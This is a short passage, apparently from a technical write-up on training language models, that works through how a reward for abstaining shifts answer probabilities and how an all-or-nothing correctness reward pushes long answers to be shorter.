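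Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, answers wrongly 50% of the time, and abstains 10% of the time. With β = 0.5, training changes these shares to about 70%, 12% and 18%. Correct answers and abstentions increase by the same proportion. On a question that the model never gets right, all the probability taken from wrong answers goes to abstention. This assumes, as before, that the model can distinguish its true answers from its false ones. A model that can't would have to abstain more to avoid errors.

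The all-or-nothing rule causes a different problem in long answers. If each claim is 95% likely to be right and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. The reward therefore favors shorter answers even when the extra claims are nearly all true. Ordinary preference pairs have the opposite bias, towards detail, and people who want a full answer may not like the shorter ones.
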